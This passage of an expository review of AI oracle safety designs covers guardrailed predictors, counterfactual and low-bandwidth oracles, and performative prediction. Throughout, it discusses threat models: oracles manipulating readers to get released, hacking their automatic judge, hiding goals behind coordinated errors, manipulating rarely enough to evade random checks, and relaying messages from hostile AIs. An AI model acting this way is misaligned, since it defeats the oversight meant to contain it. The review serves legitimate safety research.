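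A separate program, the guardrail, screens each prediction before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the prediction would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the prediction if the increase is too large. This protection fails if the Predictor underestimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers chose.

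They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they consider all the Predictors that could result from the random settings at the start of training, and sort them into narrow bands by loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction within a band. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R in every band, and therefore overall. For example, if no band had more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

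The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, sending each of them 100 safety-critical messages. The Predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one subtle form of manipulation might approve thousands of harmful messages. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could break down if harmful errors hardly affected the loss.

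They expect C to be small because training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if danger correlated with something it does select for, such as capability. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, but researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

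The argument also assumes that the initial probabilities are neutral, that nobody chose the data to steer the Predictor's effects, and that the guardrail keeps the system safe when the Predictor is perfectly honest. The designers still need a reliable way to separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this but no finished algorithm.

The guarantee does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. It therefore does not cover Tallinn's "master" program, which turns a harmless oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do.

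An important objection is that training might produce hidden goals that nobody rewarded. A system trained only to predict could develop an inner optimizer, a process that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. The system might then predict accurately almost all the time, because accuracy keeps it in use, and underestimate harm only when doing so serves that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimizer would still have to make a coordinated pattern of mistakes to get past the guardrail, and they argue that Predictors with such a pattern are extremely rare at every level of loss. The Predictor can also give explanations with its answers, and these might reveal an optimizer's goals. They concede that the Predictor could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so an optimizer might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers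 that matter for safety.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because a single hidden goal could coordinate thousands of mistakes. The objection therefore still depends on C, how common inner optimizers are among accurate Predictors, and R, whether training favours them. As a fallback that does not depend on C, Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, the Predictor should come so close to the honest posterior that the guardrail works as intended. But this is a claim about the limit, and it leaves open how dangerous a Predictor might be before it gets there.

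## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers would have no motive to manipulate its readers. The difficulty is giving such an oracle a reason to answer well.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of the answers it could give would lead people to release it. With an ordinary reward, it would give that answer. Ending the oracle's run before anyone reads the answer would remove the motive, but would also leave it no reason to be accurate. The paper's solution is to score the oracle only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

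### How the counterfactual oracle works

The design runs in episodes, each consisting of one question, answer and reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. Suppose the operators want to know F, a company's profit next year.

1. The oracle gives its prediction, a number *o*, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event happens. The operators might set the chance at 1 in 100.
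3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the prediction.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore:

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true expectation. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − *o*)².

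The best answer follows in four steps:

1. Episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure.
2. The random device sets that probability, so the oracle can improve only the expected score.
3. Nobody reads *o* after an erasure, so *o* cannot affect F.
4. The expected score is then −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − *o*)². The first term is the variance of the profit, which the oracle can't change. The second is at its best, zero, when *o* = E(F | E).

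E(F | E) is the expected profit if nobody reads the prediction. An oracle that predicts this is called counterfactual because it usually describes a world that doesn't come about. A message persuading people to release the oracle would earn no reward, since people read its messages only in episodes where the reward is zero. The oracle's reward still depends on whether the erasure happens, so the oracle must not be able to influence the random device.

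### Predictions that change the outcome

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees the prediction. If people do see it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction:

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × prediction = 4.2 + 0.6 × prediction

The counterfactual oracle predicts a profit of 6. When people read this, the profit rises to 7.8, so the prediction is 1.8 too low. An oracle scored on what happens after publication would instead look for a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true partly because people read it. The prediction *p* must satisfy *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, so it must be 10.5. That prediction is accurate only because publishing it raises the profit by 4.5.

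Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits, without a public prediction, ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, using only the erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error in the episodes with readers could not, because each company then earned 30% more than a correct counterfactual prediction, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about safety, since a network this simple could not have manipulated anyone.

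When a question concerns a disaster, people often want to know what would happen if no prediction were made. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above one half is therefore wrong. A lower forecast is also wrong, because the outbreak happens without distancing, so no published probability can be correct. A counterfactual oracle could still report that the outbreak is certain if nobody gives a warning, which is what the policymakers need to know. Holtman (2021) makes a similar point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, writing that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions,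 which prompt them to prevent the predicted harm.

The design does not need a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, considered a program that only predicts the next observation in a series and receives a special signal after each erasure. If the program assumes that the signal has arrived, it gives the counterfactual prediction; otherwise, it gives a self-confirming one. The gap between the two predictions shows how far publication could move the outcome. For the company, that gap is 4.5.

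The main restriction is on which questions the oracle can be asked. The automatic system must be able to work out the right answer after an erasure, when nobody has acted on the oracle's advice. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short list. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. For example, an oracle asked which of 100 stocks will do best over the next week could earn 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst, with evenly spaced rewards for the others. It can still make self-confirming predictions, because naming a stock may lead investors to buy it. The short list limits the harm from such predictions but does not prevent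 them. The oracle is therefore best suited to questions whose correct answer does not change when people read its response.

The reward must also end with the episode. An oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that were harmless one by one but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, but their question needs a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But they haven't judged the combinations safe, and one of them might persuade people to release both oracles. Each oracle would then have a reason to supply its half. The operators can prevent this if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, but not if only the complete answer can be checked.

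### What people could ask

In the 2019 post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful. His example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. A low-bandwidth oracle would name one team, and the operators would fund it along with another team chosen at random. They would reward the oracle if, after a year, they judged its choice the better one.

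In June 2020 Armstrong awarded the $350 prize for counterfactual questions to Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety. One of Dai's suggestions was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a research site, in some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Without an erasure, researchers could read roughly what they would have written anyway, but sooner. Another entrant proposed that the operators promise to wait a week after any erasure and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message.

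These questions are much more useful than a profit forecast, because they let people use the results of work they have not yet done. But the answers are long texts that people will want to act on. Dai went further and suggested having the oracle predict what a committee would recommend doing next, then following the recommendation. This would effectively turn the oracle into an agent, and Dai called the entry "Superintelligent Agents".

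### Erasure as training

Dai also explained the design in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In supervised learning, a program compares a system's answer with a correct answer, called the label, and training adjusts the system to reduce the difference. An erasure means that the current episode is used as a training example. Nobody may read the answer in that case because it might influence the label. Training continues as long as people use the oracle, so that it can adapt as the world changes.

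The random choice comes after the oracle has answered. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed a similar scheme for overseeing AI systems, pointed out that if the system can't predict the choice, it can't notice any difference between the episodes used for training and the rest. An oracle therefore can't misbehave only in the episodes where someone reads its answer. Dai still thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to conclude that their designs were safe, because several problems remained.

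One problem is that the oracle might manipulate the automatic judge. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the judge is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so making it hard to hack raises the old problems of confinement. Dai replied that the machine could be very simple, just holding the answer in memory and measuring its distance from the label. This is a good reply when the answer is a number, such as a profit, but it is weaker for forum posts, because judging whether two texts are similar probably requires another AI model. Dai accepted that the oracle might write text that attacked that model.

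### What training produces

The derivation also assumes that the oracle cares only about its score in the current episode. Designers can confine a reward to one episode, but the trained system may still have goals that extend beyond it. One commenter imagined a training method that leaves a model unchanged if it succeeds in an episode and randomises all its settings if it fails. Each update depends on only one episode, but running the method for long enough should produce a model whose behaviour also secures success in later episodes, since any other model would eventually fail and be randomised.

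Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead nudges the model towards whatever would have improved its score in the current episode, so it would tend to remove any behaviour that sacrifices that score for a later one. Christiano said most methods in use were known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, still thought it quite plausible that training would produce a model with longer-term goals, because such models might be simpler or easier to find.

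In the comments on *Contest*, Christiano made the more general point that one has to show that training will find a model that behaves safely, not just that a model trying to earn a high reward would do so. For example, scores alone could not distinguish a model that tried to match the label from one that valued the recorded score itself, until the latter had a chance to tamper with the judge.

Random erasures would catch a model that often manipulated people, because its answers would score badly whenever nobody read them. But they would offer little protection against a model that manipulated someone only once, just as checking a random sample of answers would probably miss a single lie.

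### Other oracles and hostile AIs

After an erasure, the operators still lack an answer and may be tempted to ask a second oracle. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. In the company example, its best prediction would be 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second oracle's prediction. If two identical oracles each expected people to turn to the other, both would have to predict 10.5, and the prediction would again be self-confirming.

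Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warned operators not to repeat the question after an erasure. One careful group can easily follow this rule, but as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, rival groups might each use a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. An erasure for one group would not hide the other groups' forecasts, so the oracles could learn from one another to make manipulative predictions. The groups could avoid this by sharing a random device, though competing traders have little reason to cooperate.

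An accurate oracle with no bad motive might also pass on a message from a hostile AI, as the entrant who suggested writing to one's past self noticed. Suppose a hostile AI would take over during the week after an erasure. It could then write the message itself, and the oracle would predict that message and show it to people in the present. If people kept using oracles, each message could also contain one from the following week, so an AI that arose decades later could reach the present through a chain of messages. The entrant called this a "bucket brigade".

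The discussion produced a partial solution, which is that operators of an oracle that predicts N days ahead should stop using oracles for N days after any erasure. This breaks the chain because the oracle always predicts a world in which an erasure has just happened, and in that world there would be no later message to pass back. Erasures are rare, so the pauses would cause little disruption, and users could insure against them. The pause gives no protection from an AI that arises within the N days. To exploit this gap, though, such an AI would have to be willing to spend resources in its own world to gain control of one where the erasure never happened, and it might not be.

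A low-bandwidth oracle poses a milder version of this danger. If one of its options would stop a hostile AI from arising, the oracle might recommend a different one, expecting the hostile AI to take over and give the oracle the highest possible reward.

### From erasure to conditioning

Because erasing real answers wastes them, Holtman proposed an oracle that erases answers only in its model of the world. In that model, people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict what happens in the model and displays it in the real world, where people can read every answer. However, the learning system has to predict the effects of a blank screen that nobody has ever seen. Holtman regarded the random erasures in the 2017 design as experiments that provide evidence of these effects. He suggested that records of people receiving answers to unrelated questions might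 do instead, since people would learn as little about the current question from those answers as from a blank screen.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models, treating them as predictors of what data would appear under given conditions. They worried that a model that accounted for its own influence would steer towards worlds that are easier to predict, such as ones in which humans are dead. One remedy is to ask for a prediction about a world in which people ignore the model's output. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something unusual had happened in that world, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over.

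Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested that people commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number. The model would then predict what happens if that number comes up, which is equivalent to assuming that its output is erased. They were still pessimistic, because the model might predict that an AI had hacked the generator, and other AIs in the predicted world might forecast the model's output and act on their forecasts even if people ignored that output. They were somewhat more hopeful about predictions of worlds without powerful AI, but this restriction rules out many of the questions people most want to ask about the future.

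### Predicting the world with readers

More recent work has tried to make safe predictions about what will happen when people do read the answer. Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. In their epidemic example, the forecaster would predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions would hold whatever policymakers did. This works if the listed responses cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome.

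They also proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a founder asks an oracle for the probability that her startup will succeed, and her investors read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the true probability will match the announcement. If it announces 1, the true probability will be 0.95. Under the squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the correct forecast of 0.9, but 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 for announcing 1, so the oracle does better by exaggerating. The penalty for announcing 0.1 is also 0.09, so the rule gives the oracle no reason to prefer the correct forecast that leads to success over the one that leads to failure.

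Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to score an estimate of the difference between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes predictors compete so that one gains only what another loses, which removes their incentive to influence which action people take. Small experiments supported this result.

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual oracle because anyone who asks a question already knows that they will read the answer, so a prediction that assumes they won't describes the wrong situation. This is a good objection in the founder's case, but it matters much less in the epidemic, where the policymakers want to know what would happen without a warning. Heitzig worries about the oracle's freedom to choose between several self-confirming answers, not about its influence on people, which he regards as the point of asking it. Bengio and colleagues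 would leave that choice to explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values determined by a mathematical rule.

In simple cases, the set is a range from the counterfactual prediction, which is what would happen if the oracle gave no information, to the self-confirming prediction. People would reach the self-confirming prediction by starting with the counterfactual one, seeing what announcing it would lead to, announcing that instead, and so on. For the company in the 2017 example, this gives 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and eventually 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

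The method loses precision and can miss possibilities. Heitzig assumes the startup would have a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gave no information. His basic rule then leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because repeated announcements starting from 0.4 would lead down to 0.1. A more even-handed version includes every self-confirming value but reports a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which would hardly help the founder decide.
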